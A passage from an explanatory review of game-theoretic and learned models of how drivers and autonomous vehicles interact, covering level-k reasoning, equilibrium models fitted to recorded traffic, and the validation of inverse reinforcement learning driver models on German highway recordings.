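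A collision costs 1,000 points, leaving the road 500, coming too close to another car 100, and straying into a wrong lane 50. Each metre still to go to the target lane costs 5 points, and each metre per second of speed earns 1. To score a plan, the driver also has to predict the other cars:

1. Find the best plan for each car on the assumption that all the others are standing still. These are the level-0 plans.
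2. Find the best plan for each car if the others carry out their level-0 plans. These are the level-1 plans.
3. Do the same against the level-1 plans to get the level-2 plans.
4. Carry out the first action of the plan for the driver's own level, then start again a quarter of a second later.

A driver heading straight for the target lane at 5 metres per second (18 km/h), the top speed in this simulator, earns about 17 points more over the next second by keeping that speed than by braking hard. If the driver predicts that another car will be too close at the end of that second, the penalty is 51 points after shrinking, so braking is better. Braking hard from this speed stops the car in exactly one second, so a one-second plan is just long enough. At 50 km/h, stopping would take 2.8 seconds and the driver would notice the danger too late. Planning two seconds ahead would mean comparing 1.7 million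 plans.

A level-0 driver treats approaching cars as stationary and pushes in front of them. A level-1 driver waits because it expects other drivers to do this, and a level-2 driver goes because it expects them to wait. In the highway simulator, the level-0 driver was cautious and never changed lanes, so the same level number describes quite different behaviour in the two simulators.

These drivers also see far better than the highway drivers did. They know the exact position, speed and heading of every nearby car, and even its target lane, as if everyone always indicated correctly. Their reasoning is bounded by its depth and by the one-second horizon. They also treat the others' predicted plans as fixed, so they can't plan to edge forward to make another car brake.

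### Copying the planner

With two other cars nearby, a single level-2 decision takes six searches: three for level-0 plans, two for level-1 plans and one for the driver's own plan. Together these searches cover 7,776 plans, and a single driver repeats them four times per simulated second. Tian and colleagues wanted to run thousands of simulations, so they trained a neural network to predict the planner's choice directly from the situation. This is imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's decisions. Here the expert is the planning program, so the network learns nothing from human driving.

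The simplest method is to record the planner's decisions and train the network on them. But the network then learns only about situations the planner gets into. A small steering error can take the car somewhere the planner would never go, where the network may make a larger error. In one simulation, a network trained this way failed to steer around the central island of a roundabout.

Tian and colleagues therefore used the DAgger ("Dataset Aggregation") algorithm. While the network drives, the program checks what the planner would have done in each situation and adds every disagreement to the training data. The network is then retrained and drives again. A network trained this way got around the island.

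The final network agreed with the planner in 97.8% of new test situations. At four decisions per second, that would amount to one disagreement every 11 seconds if they were evenly spread. Many disagreements may be harmless, since the driver can correct them a quarter of a second later.

The researchers trained policies for a four-way intersection, a T-junction and a roundabout, and combined these to model larger road networks. A car uses the policy for the nearest intersection and considers only the cars close by. The largest example had 15 intersections and 30 cars, half at level 1 and half at level 2.

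When a level-1 and a level-2 driver met, one generally waited while the other went. Groups of level-1 drivers sometimes deadlocked because they all waited, and groups of level-2 drivers sometimes collided. Tian and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations for each combination of levels, number of cars and type of intersection. The success rate, meaning the share of simulations with neither a collision nor a deadlock, fell as they added cars. It was lowest when all the drivers were level-2, and higher at roundabouts than at the other intersections.

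### Estimating a driver's level

An AV that knew the levels of the drivers around it could go ahead of the level-1 drivers and wait for the level-2 drivers. The AV in this study estimates them. It keeps a probability for each level for each nearby driver, and after every quarter of a second it compares the driver's action with the one predicted by each level. If both levels predicted the same action, the probabilities stay as they are. Otherwise, the level with the closer prediction gains:

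new probability = 0.4 × old probability + 0.6

The other level keeps its old value, and the AV then rescales the two so that they add up to 100%.

Suppose the AV starts by assigning a 50% probability to each level. The level-1 model predicts that the other car will brake, the level-2 model predicts that it will accelerate, and the car brakes. The value for level 1 rises to 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.8, while the value for level 2 stays at 0.5. Dividing both by their sum, 1.3, gives probabilities of 61.5% and 38.5%. A second match for level 1 would raise its probability to 68.8%, and a third to 73.7%.

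The size of the gain doesn't depend on how accurate the prediction was. If level 1 predicts hard braking, level 2 predicts acceleration, and the car holds its speed, level 2 gains the full amount because it was closer, even though both were wrong. A driver who resembles neither model therefore still gets a label.

The AV then plans its next second as if the more likely level were certain, which can be risky. In the slip-road game, a 38.5% chance that the other driver goes is well above the 5.4% threshold for yielding. An AV that weighed both possibilities would therefore yield, but one that assumes the other driver is at level 1 would go. Replanning every quarter of a second makes this less dangerous than in a single-move game, provided the AV still has room to brake.

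The AV quickly corrects a wrong belief once the other driver's actions contradict it. Even if the AV is certain that the driver is level 2, one action that fits level 1 better reduces that probability to 62.5%, and a second reduces it to 45.5%, so level 1 can become the more likely estimate within half a second. The weakness is that the belief can't change when both levels predict the same action.

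### Tests against simulated drivers

Tian and colleagues compared this AV with a rule-based one that follows a fixed path and controls only its speed. If a car within 14 metres has a path that crosses its own, the rule-based AV picks the acceleration that keeps it furthest from the nearest such car. Otherwise it speeds up.

Both AVs drove through a model of a small area of Los Angeles with a four-way intersection, a roundabout and two T-junctions. The other cars were all at level 1, all at level 2, or an even mixture of the two. For each setting, the researchers counted how many of 2,000 runs ended in a collision and how many ended in a deadlock, meaning the AV avoided collisions but failed to get through within 300 seconds.

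The AV that estimates levels did better overall than the rule-based AV. Its collisions and deadlocks both increased with traffic and were most frequent among level-2 drivers. At a single intersection, its success rate was close to that of a level-1 driver among level-2 drivers or a level-2 driver among level-1 drivers, the best combinations of fixed levels. As traffic increased, the rule-based AV's deadlocks rose sharply, while its collisions increased at first and then fell in dense traffic because it kept yielding.

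The setup of this comparison favoured the AV that estimates levels, because the AV had the same actions, reward and planning horizon as the drivers around it, and each driver fitted one of its two models. The test shows that the AV can tell two known programs apart quickly enough to be useful, but not that people fall into the same two groups.

The rule-based AV's 14-metre threshold was also a poor choice. Tian and colleagues later varied it and scored each run by collisions, deadlocks and speed, counting a collision twice as much as a deadlock. Thresholds between 11.5 and 13 metres worked well in all three kinds of traffic, while larger ones made the AV too cautious. Tian and colleagues do not report how the tuned version compares with the AV that estimates levels, so part of that AV's lead may come from the rule-based AV's poorly chosen threshold.

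Greater caution was not always safer. In one run, the rule-based AV stopped inside the roundabout for a car on its right that was still quite far away. A level-2 driver on its left expected it to continue, didn't slow down, and hit it.

The AV that estimates levels failed differently. It and a level-1 driver waited for each other at a roundabout for so long that the run counted as a deadlock. Tian and colleagues suggest increasing the 0.6 in the update so that the AV learns faster. But two informative actions are already enough to reverse any belief, so the deadlock may occur because a waiting car provides too few of them.

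### Tests with recordings and people

The researchers checked their simulated drivers against INTERACTION, a public collection of recorded traffic. They simulated two scenes from a T-junction, starting the cars from their recorded positions. In each scene, one car was at level 2 and the others at level 1, and the simulation closely matched the recording. This is weak evidence for level-k reasoning, because any model with one type of driver who goes and another who waits can reproduce most scenes in which one car goes first.

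They also compared average speeds in 56 recorded scenes with those in 2,000 simulations. Speeds changed similarly in both as the number of cars grew, but the simulated cars were slower, partly because some real drivers exceeded the simulator's limit of 5 metres per second. The simulated averages fell within the margins of error of the recorded ones, but those margins were wide because there were few recorded scenes. Neither check tested whether the AV could estimate a real driver's level.

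Only the earlier version was tested with people. In *Adaptive Game-Theoretic Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicle Control at Roundabouts*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2018) simulated an AV and one other car. Against level-1 and level-2 drivers, the AV succeeded in 93.4% of 1,000 runs, meaning that both cars reached their lanes without colliding, deadlocking, leaving the road or crossing into oncoming traffic. Seven people then controlled the other car with a keyboard, ten times each, and the success rate was 88.6%. With only 70 runs, chance could explain the difference. Tian and colleagues add that people may have driven more aggressively than usual because nobody could get hurt.

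One of these people first accelerated towards the roundabout, so the AV classified the person as level 2 and slowed down. The person then noticed how close the cars were and braked, so the AV switched to level 1 and went first. The quick switch was useful here, but it also shows that the estimate has little to do with a person's depth of reasoning. This version multiplied the previous probability of level 2 by 0.4, then added 0.6 if the latest action fitted level 2. The result is at least 60% after a match and at most 40% otherwise, so the latest informative action alone decided the label.

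### When the other driver is estimating too

Human drivers also form opinions about the AV. Suppose a driver wrongly thinks a cautious AV is aggressive, and brakes. If the AV assumes the driver knows it is cautious, it will take the braking as a sign of timidity and may go. But the driver might have braked only because they thought the AV was aggressive, and may stop yielding after learning that it is cautious.

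The level-k models can't represent drivers who learn from repeated encounters with AVs. A level-1 driver always assumes the AV will treat other cars as parked, and a level-2 driver always assumes the AV is level 1. A person who learned over several encounters that AVs usually yield might start to push in, and the AV would label this person level 2 and yield again.

In *How Shall I Drive?* (2019), other researchers simulated cars that estimate each other's intentions. A car that assumed the other already knew its intentions misread the other car's intentions. Two identical cars could also get stuck because both kept making the same move at the same time. Giving the cars clearly different settings could break the deadlock.

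In *When Shall I Be Empathetic?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) simulated two cars that arrived at an intersection with wrong beliefs about each other's aggressiveness. They call a car "empathetic" if it allows that the other may have misjudged it. When both cars were aggressive but believed that both were cautious, or the reverse, empathetic cars estimated each other's aggressiveness more accurately and earned higher rewards.

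The effect on collisions is clearest in a simulated intersection by Soltanian and Zhang (2025), in *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games for Mutual Learning*. They ran the same 300 pairs of cars, with randomly chosen levels of aggressiveness, under different assumptions:

| What each car assumes or does | Collisions in 300 runs |
|---|---|
| Knows the other's aggressiveness | 0 |
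| Estimates it, assuming the other already knows its own | 12 |
| Estimates it, allowing for the other's learning | 4 |
| Also chooses actions that reveal its own aggressiveness | 0 |

In the last row, the car incurs a penalty for leaving the other car with a wrong estimate. With a penalty a tenth as large, one collision occurred. However, to allow for the other's learning, each car needed information about how the other learns and its initial beliefs. Soltanian and Zhang acknowledge that this information may be unavailable when the other driver is a person. Both drivers were simulated in all of these results.

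### A different game in each driver's head

The cars in these simulations use the same model of the game, apart from a few unknown numbers that they estimate. In a hypergame, the players can have different models of the game, and some may not realise that the models differ. *Hypergame-based Cognition Modeling and Intention Interpretation for Human-Driven Vehicles* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a human driver among AVs that communicate with one another by radio.

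Each driver tries to minimise a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. The cost grows as the car departs from its intended path and speed, and as it steers, brakes or accelerates. Drivers weight these terms differently, and the weights describe their driving style. Avoiding collisions is a fixed constraint and has no weight.

The human driver has a cognitive limit and a perceptual limit. Under the cognitive limit, the driver can't know an AV's exact weights, only its general style, such as aggressive or conservative, and so assumes typical weights for that style. The cognitive threshold ε_c is the largest distance between any AV's true weights and the typical ones. Under the perceptual limit, the driver doesn't change course for an improvement smaller than a threshold ε_p.

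| Driving style | In the human driver's picture | In the AVs' picture |
|---|---|---|
| The human driver's | exact | estimated from observed driving |
| The AVs' | typical for the general style | exact |

The AVs also know that the human driver understands the situation differently, and they work out what the driver expects of them. The driver is unaware of any difference. Chen and colleagues call this a level-2 hypergame, but the number is unrelated to level-k reasoning. The driver computes a complete equilibrium between all the cars, using the wrong weights for the AVs. This driver therefore has unlimited reasoning but poor information, the opposite of a level-k driver at Tian and colleagues' intersections.

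In a hyper Nash equilibrium, each driver acts sensibly according to their own picture. Given what the others really do, no AV can lower its cost by changing its actions alone, and the human driver can't lower theirs by more than ε_p. Chen and colleagues prove that the cars reach such an equilibrium if the AVs know the human driver's true weights and ε_p is at least L × ε_c, where L is a positive constant.

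Suppose L is 5 and the typical weights are off by at most 0.2. This error then raises the driver's cost by at most 1, and a driver who ignores differences of that size has no reason to drive differently. The proof doesn't give a value for L on a real road, but its formula for L includes the square root of the number of AVs. If the other constants stayed the same, four times as many AVs would double the increase in cost that the driver must be willing to ignore.

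Chen and colleagues support the perceptual limit with research on drivers who ignore small changes in what they see, such as distance or relative speed. But ε_p concerns small differences in cost, and a driver could notice that a gap had changed without knowing which response was slightly better. The modelled driver also never revises the typical weights, even when the AVs do something unexpected.

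The experiments simulated one human-driven car in the left lane of a highway and three AVs in the right lane, one of which moved left. The AVs estimated the weights that made the human driver's observed path optimal, given what that driver expected of them. When the AVs planned with these weights, every car reached its destination without breaking a constraint in all runs. In 1,000 runs where the AVs used inaccurate weights and ignored the driver's different understanding of the situation, the success rate was low, even when the weights were only slightly wrong.

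The AVs achieved the perfect result only after they had observed the driver through the complete manoeuvre, then gone back to the start and planned it again with what they had learned. An AV on the road can't replay its encounter with a stranger. The "human" was also a program that followed exactly the model the AVs were fitting, and the AVs knew where it was going. Chen and colleagues used no people or recorded traffic, so the experiments can't show whether real drivers simplify AVs' behaviour into a few styles.

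In a second experiment, the AVs had to learn during a six-second lane change divided into five stages. They learned nothing useful in the first 1.2 seconds because the cars had not yet affected one another, and the human driver would have acted the same way with any weights. After the second stage, 2.4 seconds into the lane change, the cars had begun to interact and the error in the estimated weights had fallen below 4%. At their starting speed, the cars would have travelled about 24 metres by then.

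## A recorded city intersection that compared level-k with equilibrium play

In *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality*, Sarkar and Czarnecki (2020) tested level-k and Nash equilibrium models of drivers on the same recorded traffic. Equilibrium play with errors described the drivers better in most versions of the test. But the level-k models went no higher than level 1, and it is rarely possible to tell from a traffic recording why a driver waited.

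### An intersection filmed from above

A drone filmed a busy intersection with traffic lights in Waterloo, Canada, around midday. The recording covers 3,649 vehicles and 264 pedestrians, and contains 43,765 decision points. Traffic lights determine who goes first in most cases, so Sarkar and Czarnecki studied the drivers who still had to judge for themselves, mainly those turning left across oncoming traffic or turning right on red.

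A new game starts every second for each turning car and covers the next five seconds. The players are the turning car, the cars in lanes that cross its path, and the cars directly ahead of those. The paper gives the number of games as 12,526 in one place and about 23,000 in another.

### First a manoeuvre, then a trajectory

The games are hierarchical. Each driver first chooses a manoeuvre, such as waiting for an oncoming car, making the turn or following the car in front. There are nine manoeuvres, each with a normal and an aggressive version, and a driver can choose only those that suit the situation. The driver then chooses a trajectory, which is the exact path and speed. A driver who has decided to slow down can't pick a trajectory that speeds up.

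The reward for a trajectory has three parts:

reward = 0.25 × safety + 0.5 × pedestrians + 0.25 × progress

safety = erf((d − d\*) / 2σ)

Here d is the smallest gap to another car, d\* is the gap considered safe for the manoeuvre, and σ reflects how much drivers differ about what is safe. The function erf is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1 that passes through 0 when d equals d\*. The pedestrian term is −1 if the driver fails to wait for a pedestrian with right of way, and 1 otherwise. Progress is the length of the trajectory divided by 100 metres, capped at 1.

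Suppose there are no pedestrians and a driver could turn along a 30-metre path, leaving exactly the safe gap. Turning earns 0 + 0.5 + 0.075 = 0.575. Waiting at a comfortable distance earns 0.25 + 0.5 + 0 = 0.75, so the driver waits. The driver would turn only if the safety score for turning exceeded 0.7. Sarkar and Czarnecki chose the three weights by hand, and doubling the weight on progress would lower that threshold to 0.4.

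A driver can't consider every trajectory another car might follow, so the researchers tried three ways of sampling them. The driver considers a single typical trajectory, the typical one plus random variations, or the typical one plus the extremes that the lane and the car's speed limits allow.

They solved each game from the bottom up. For every combination of manoeuvres, they worked out which trajectories the drivers would choose and the resulting rewards. They then put those rewards in a table like the one for the slip road, with manoeuvres in place of "go" and "yield".

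### The competing drivers

Level-0 drivers in this study consider only their own rewards and follow one of two rules. The optimistic rule, maxmax, picks the action with the best possible outcome, and the cautious rule, maxmin, picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. On the slip road, an optimistic driver goes, because going can earn 10 and yielding at most 6. A cautious driver yields, because the worst outcome of yielding is 4, while the worst outcome of going is −100.

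From these drivers, Sarkar and Czarnecki built three families of models for the choice of manoeuvre:

- In the first, everyone is at level 0.
- In the second, some drivers are at level 0 and the rest at level 1. A level-1 driver expects the others to follow the level-0 rule exactly.
- In the third, every driver aims for a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

Drivers in all three families make quantal errors. Unlike drivers in the quantal response equilibrium described earlier, those in the third family don't expect errors from anyone else.

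Drivers in every family choose a trajectory by the optimistic or the cautious rule. Even the equilibrium drivers are therefore bounded, because they reason about each other's manoeuvres but not their exact paths. Two sampling methods combined with two trajectory rules give four versions, and the single typical trajectory adds only a fifth because it leaves drivers nothing to choose. The first two families each have two kinds of level-0 driver, which brings the total to 25 models.

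### How the models were scored

For each recorded manoeuvre, the researchers calculated how much lower its payoff was than that of the manoeuvre the model recommended. They assumed that these losses follow an exponential distribution, in which small losses are common and large ones rare. The sharpness λ is then one divided by the average loss. They let λ vary with the car's position, speed and aggressiveness, the traffic light, and the presence of pedestrians and other vehicles. For the second family, they also estimated the proportion of level-1 drivers, which was about half.

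The equilibrium model with optimistic trajectory choices and sampled extremes had the highest sharpness, 190.8. At that value, the average loss is about 0.005 on a scale from −0.75 to 1. A driver choosing between two manoeuvres would pick the worse one 13% of the time if it scored 0.01 lower, but only about once in 14,000 choices if it scored 0.05 lower.

This measure favours the equilibrium family when a game has more than one equilibrium, because it compares the driver with whichever equilibrium is nearest. On the slip road, a driver goes in one equilibrium and yields in the other, so either choice counts as a loss of zero. Two drivers who both go and collide would therefore be scored as making no error. Sarkar and Czarnecki checked that every manoeuvre game had at least one equilibrium, but they don't report how many had several. There may be few, since an oncoming driver with right of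 way often has no manoeuvre that amounts to yielding.

A test on held-out data avoids this problem. Sarkar and Czarnecki fitted each model to a random 75% of the data, measured how much probability it gave to the manoeuvres in the other 25%, and repeated this 30 times. For the slip road, the same model would give each action a probability of 50%, so it would score poorly whichever one the driver took. Sarkar and Czarnecki don't say whether they kept all of a car's games on the same side of the split. If they didn't, a model could be fitted to a driver's choice at one second and tested on the same driver's choice a second later.

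### What fitted and what predicted

The two equilibrium models that sampled extreme trajectories fitted best. They scored −264 and −268 on the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters and gives better models lower scores. On held-out data, four of the five equilibrium models beat every level-0 and level-1 model. The fifth, in which drivers imagined a single trajectory for each of the other cars, predicted worst of all 25 models.

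So changing only how trajectories were sampled could move the equilibrium models from the top of the ranking to the bottom. Sarkar and Czarnecki recommend a level-0 or level-1 model for an AV that only has enough computing time to consider one trajectory per car.

The best model also depended on the situation. The table gives the highest average sharpness that any version in each family reached.

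| Situation | Level 0 only | Levels 0 and 1 | Equilibrium with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing to turn left | 23.6 | 22.4 | 27.7 |
| Turning left | 79.3 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| Preparing to turn right | 95.7 | 101.1 | 97.5 |
| Turning right | 860.5 | 730.6 | 759.5 |
| Driving aggressively | 117.6 | 114.2 | 114.2 |
| Not driving aggressively | 59.7 | 57.2 | 65.0 |

Differences between families are small compared with those between situations. Level-k reasoning also had more chances to do well, since each of the first two columns shows the best of ten models and the last shows the best of five. High sharpness doesn't necessarily mean that drivers thought carefully. If all the available manoeuvres earn nearly the same, as they may for a driver already halfway through a right turn, the driver loses little by choosing any of them.

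In this test, models with limited reasoning depth did no better than models of equilibrium play with errors. The test can't rule out deeper level-k reasoning, because it included no level-2 drivers. Sarkar and Czarnecki also set the weights by hand, so a family of models may have done well because its assumptions about reasoning happened to compensate for wrong payoffs.

### Three explanations for the same merges

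Suppose a camera films thousands of merges on the slip road, each between two drivers it never sees again, and finds that 19% of drivers go. At least three models explain this:

| Model | Reward for a crash | Drivers who go | Drivers who go if going first earns 20 instead of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal response equilibrium, sharpness 0.1 | −100 | 19% | 23% |
| 19% level-2 and 81% level-1 drivers, no errors | −100 | 19% | 19% |
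| Symmetric Nash equilibrium, no errors | −20 | 19% | 38% |

In the first model drivers make mistakes, in the second they hold wrong beliefs, and in the third they reason perfectly but mind a crash less. In all three, both drivers go in about 3.5% of meetings and both wait in about 66%. More recordings of the same kind would not distinguish the models, because each outcome has the same predicted frequency in all three.

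Economists call this an identification problem. One solution, shown in the last column, is to change the rewards and see how people respond. An experimenter can pay more for going first. A traffic researcher can compare quiet and busy hours, but doesn't know whether being in a hurry raises the reward from 10 to 20 or only to 12.

Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2023), in *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving*, tackle the problem from the other side by assuming a way of reasoning and working out which payoffs would make the recorded choice sensible. In their example, a driver waits to turn right while another car speeds up. Waiting scores 0.5 for safety and 0.1 for progress, and turning scores −0.9 and 1. If w is the weight on safety and the rest goes to progress, waiting is the better choice when

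0.5w + 0.1(1 − w) ≥ −0.9w + (1 − w)

which means that w is at least 39%. But this holds only if the driver expected the other car to speed up. A driver who follows the cautious or the optimistic rule has no such expectation, so the same wait implies a different range of weights. The researchers found that estimating the weights from data made predictions significantly more accurate whichever way of reasoning they assumed. This suggests that the hand-set weights in the earlier comparison cost all the models some accuracy.

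Assumptions about how drivers reason can change the payoffs estimated from their behaviour. In *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021) estimated drivers' payoffs and reasoning levels together from recordings of 30 forced merges, where one car's lane ends. The drivers with right of way appeared to care mostly about progress and comfort, while the merging drivers appeared to balance these with safety. When the researchers instead assumed that everyone was at level 1, both groups in the same recordings appeared to care mainly about safety and comfort.

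On 15 further merges, the version with mixed levels reproduced 93% of the decisions about whether to yield, compared with 73% when every driver was at level 1 and 60% for a model with a fixed leader and follower. With two drivers per merge, that would be 28, 22 and 18 decisions out of 30. This is modest evidence that drivers differ in how they reason. It can't show whether level-k predicts decisions better than equilibrium play, because the researchers tested no equilibrium model.

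Laboratory researchers can ask people what they expect others to do, which isn't possible with drivers filmed by a drone. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) had 394 students choose strategies for a repeated game in which two players can cooperate or exploit each other. A student who always exploits the other player may expect opponents to choose at random, which points to level 1, or may expect them to exploit too, which points to level 2. Because the choice is the same in both cases, Gill and Rosokha also asked the students to report their beliefs.

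### Replacing errors with a standard of safety

Sarkar and Czarnecki came to distrust the sharpness parameter. With Larson, they argued that it can become a catch-all for indifference, conflicting aims and faults in the model. *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior* (Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki, 2021) replaced it with a safety standard that varies between drivers, from −1 for the least demanding to 1 for the most. A driver compares by progress only those actions that are safer than this standard.

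Their level-0 driver can change behaviour during an encounter. Accommodating drivers wait and non-accommodating drivers proceed, but either type switches to the other action when its first choice isn't safe enough. A level-1 driver judges which type the other driver seems to be, uses each move to narrow down that driver's safety standard, and chooses a best response. For example, if the other car proceeds although waiting would have scored 0.3 for safety, its driver, if accommodating, must have a standard above 0.3.

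The researchers tested the model on 1,678 left and right turns from Waterloo and from intersections in Germany. The table shows the share of turns that each model could reproduce.

| Model | Waterloo, left | Waterloo, right | Germany, left | Germany, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating level 0 | 82% | 91% | 92% | 82% |
| New level 1 | 55% | 65% | 51% | 53% |
| Older quantal level-k, sharpness 0.5 | 34% | 43% | 38% | 44% |
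| Equilibrium, any safe enough action | 69% | 90% | 70% | 53% |

The accommodating driver, who doesn't reason about anyone else, does best because most people who turn across traffic give way. The new level-1 model did better than the older level-k model, but the comparison was uneven. A new model scored a match if any pair of safety standards could produce the recorded behaviour, whereas the older one had to give that behaviour a probability of at least 50%. The researchers also didn't hold out any turns to check whether a driver's fitted standard predicts their next decision.

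The equilibrium model matched more turns than the new level-1 model in three of the four columns and tied in the last. The researchers still consider level 1 more reasonable, because the equilibrium model relied on drivers having very low safety standards, averaging between −0.84 and −0.94. They may be right, but the identification problem arises again here, because their preference for level 1 depends on how much safety drivers actually want, which they did not measure.

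The framework also includes a planner for AVs, which keeps every model consistent with the other driver's behaviour so far and plans for the worst case among them. In a simulated scene where a car in the wrong lane tries to merge just before an intersection, this planner crashed in 5.3% of runs. The older level-1 model crashed less often, in 2.6% of runs, because it drives more conservatively on the assumption that other drivers are optimistic and will push ahead.

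### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Some recent studies support modelling drivers as error-prone but don't test how deeply they reason. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality*, fitted a quantal response equilibrium to left turns in Florida and predicted about 79% of the drivers' choices to speed up, slow down or hold their speed. They compared it with an error-free Nash equilibrium but not with level-k. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) fitted the same kind of equilibrium to lane changes among AVs and human drivers. The equilibrium described the data much better than a model with only constant terms, which ignores the surrounding traffic. The Californian highway study lacked this benchmark.

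Pham, Tran and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *EvoQRE*, using traffic simulations based on Waymo's public recordings. They measured how surprising the recorded movements were under each model, in bits per action, where lower is better. Their quantal response equilibrium scored 2.83, and two models based on levels of reasoning scored 2.94 and 2.98. The 0.11-bit difference between the equilibrium model and the better of the other two means that it gave the recorded movements about 8% more probability on average.

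Both approaches did much better than a game-theoretic model with perfectly rational drivers, which scored 3.44. But a model that generates traffic without a game scored 2.87, ahead of both level-based models. The programs also differ in how they represent traffic and learn from it, so the 8% can't be credited to the drivers' beliefs alone. Isolating the effect of those beliefs would require running both kinds of reasoning in the same program, with the same payoffs and training.

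## Two drivers merging, and a model built on risk rather than best response

Some AVs use a model of the driver next to them to predict how that driver would respond to each action the AV could take, then take the action with the best predicted outcome. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2022), in *A Human Factors Approach to Validating Driver Models for Interaction-aware Automated Vehicles*, point out that researchers show such controllers working in simulation but rarely compare their driver models with real driving. They tested one of these models on recordings of German highways, and its manoeuvre matched the human driver's in only 40% of cases. They then had pairs of people merge in a simulator, and built a different kind of model, in which a driver keeps to a plan until a collision seems too likely.

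### Planning around someone's response

An AV that treats other cars as moving obstacles drives defensively. If it needs a gap of 20 metres and the next lane offers 12, it waits, although most people would brake a little for a car that started to nudge in. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, designed a controller that counts on such responses. Let x be the current positions and speeds, A the AV's planned actions over the next few steps, and H the person's actions over the same steps. The controller solves two problems, one inside the other:

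H\*(A) = the H that maximises the person's reward, given x and A

A\* = the A that maximises the AV's reward, given x and H\*(A)

For each plan it considers, the AV works out the person's best response, and it picks the plan that leaves the AV best off. It carries out the first step and plans again. This is a Stackelberg game with the AV as leader, like the one in Li and colleagues' highway simulator, except that the controller there prepared for the least favourable response instead of the one best for the other driver.

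In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), the AV merged in front of a person because it expected the person to brake. It also blocked two lanes to make a driver move to a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection to get the other driver to go first. Nobody had programmed these moves as signals. The AV also probed people to learn about their driving style or attention, for example by inching forward at an intersection, whereas the AVs that estimate reasoning levels only watch.

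All this depends on knowing the person's reward. Sadigh and colleagues estimated it by inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from recorded behaviour to the rewards that would explain it. The researcher writes down a list of features that a driver might care about, such as speed or distance to other cars, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. The method then looks for the weights that make the recorded driving most probable, assuming that

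P(H) is proportional to exp(reward of H)

This is the quantal response formula with a sharpness of 1, applied to whole trajectories instead of single actions. The modelled person therefore makes errors while the weights are being learned, but responds perfectly when the AV plans.

Suppose a driver behind a lorry moves left into a tight gap. The move adds 3 units of speed and 0.4 units of closeness to another car. With weights of 0.5 on speed and 10 on closeness, moving scores 1.5 − 4 = −2.5 relative to staying, so its probability is 8%. With a closeness weight of 1, the difference is +1.1 and the probability is 75%. Because the driver did move, the method favours the lower weight, and the fitted model describes a driver who cares little about being close to other cars.

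The demonstrations came from a driving simulator, as Sadigh explains in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*. People also drove the other car in the user studies, and the results suggested that the AV could get them to slow down or change lanes. But Siebinga and colleagues doubt that such tests carry over to real roads. A person looking down on two cars on a screen feels no motion and faces no danger. Other researchers simulate the human driver with a second model that nobody has checked either.

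### Which manoeuvre, and how

Trying an unproven controller on a public road could be dangerous, so Siebinga and colleagues propose testing its driver model on recorded traffic first:

1. Choose recordings made without the drivers' knowledge, for example by drone, and have a program extract every instance of one type of situation. This stops researchers from picking convenient examples.
2. Compare tactical behaviour, meaning which manoeuvre the driver carries out.
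3. Compare operational behaviour, meaning how the driver carries it out, with measures suited to that manoeuvre. Leave out anything that the people in the recordings never did, such as crashing.

A single error score would not show the difference between the last two steps, because a predicted path might stay within a metre of the real one and still pass through the car in the next lane.

The researchers replicated the driver model of Sadigh and colleagues with small changes and tested it on HighD, a collection of drone recordings from six places on German highways. A program found 5,581 cases in which a driver moved one lane to the left. The researchers left out moves to the right because German drivers must return to the right-hand lane when it is free, and the model's reward function does not include this rule. The reward function has four features: keeping to a preferred speed, staying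 in the middle of a lane, staying on the road, and keeping away from other cars.

The researchers fitted a separate set of weights to each lane change, then started the model from the same position with perfect knowledge of where every other car would go. These conditions favoured the model, since it had to reproduce only the scene it had been fitted to.

| What the fitted driver did | Number | Share |
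|---|---|---|
| Changed lanes, as the person had | 1,318 | 40.2% |
| Collided with another car | 875 | 26.7% |
| Stayed in lane behind another car | 593 | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% |

These shares cover only the 3,279 cases in which the method found weights. In the other 2,302 it found none, usually because it was moving towards weights that rewarded driving at the wrong speed. If we count those cases as failures too, the model reproduced 24% of the lane changes.

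Many of the collisions have the same cause as the low closeness weight in the example. The "too close" region around each car has a fixed size and shape, and people often enter it when they change lanes. The method can fit this behaviour only by giving closeness a low weight. The fitted driver then gains little by moving left, so it stays in its lane, and because the penalty for being close to other cars is small, it runs into the one ahead.

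When the fitted drivers did change lanes, they left less time to collision than people do. Time to collision is the gap to the car ahead divided by the closing speed. Siebinga and colleagues averaged its inverse at the moment of the lane change and found 0.19 per second for people and 0.47 for the model, which correspond to 5.3 and 2.1 seconds. Fitted drivers that stayed in their lane closed in on the car ahead and tailgated, whereas people drift back and forth around a following distance they like.

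The 40% is a poor result for this reward function, but it doesn't show that inverse reinforcement learning fails in general. The fitted driver plans only five steps ahead, a horizon taken from Sadigh and colleagues, and each step lasts a twenty-fifth of a second to match the frame rate of the recordings. At the average speed of 29.7 metres per second, the driver plans about 6 metres ahead. No weights could make it attractive, over a fifth of a second, to squeeze into a slow left lane in order to pass a lorry half a minute later. Siebinga and colleagues left longer horizons to future work.

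The sample also included only drivers who changed lanes, so a model that always predicted a lane change would have scored 100%. Siebinga and colleagues didn't connect the model to a controller, so they can't say how often its mistakes would cause problems for an AV. If the model wrongly predicts that other drivers will leave very small margins, the AV might just become overcautious, but if it wrongly predicts that a driver will stay in lane, the AV could accelerate into that driver's path.

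### Two people and one merge point

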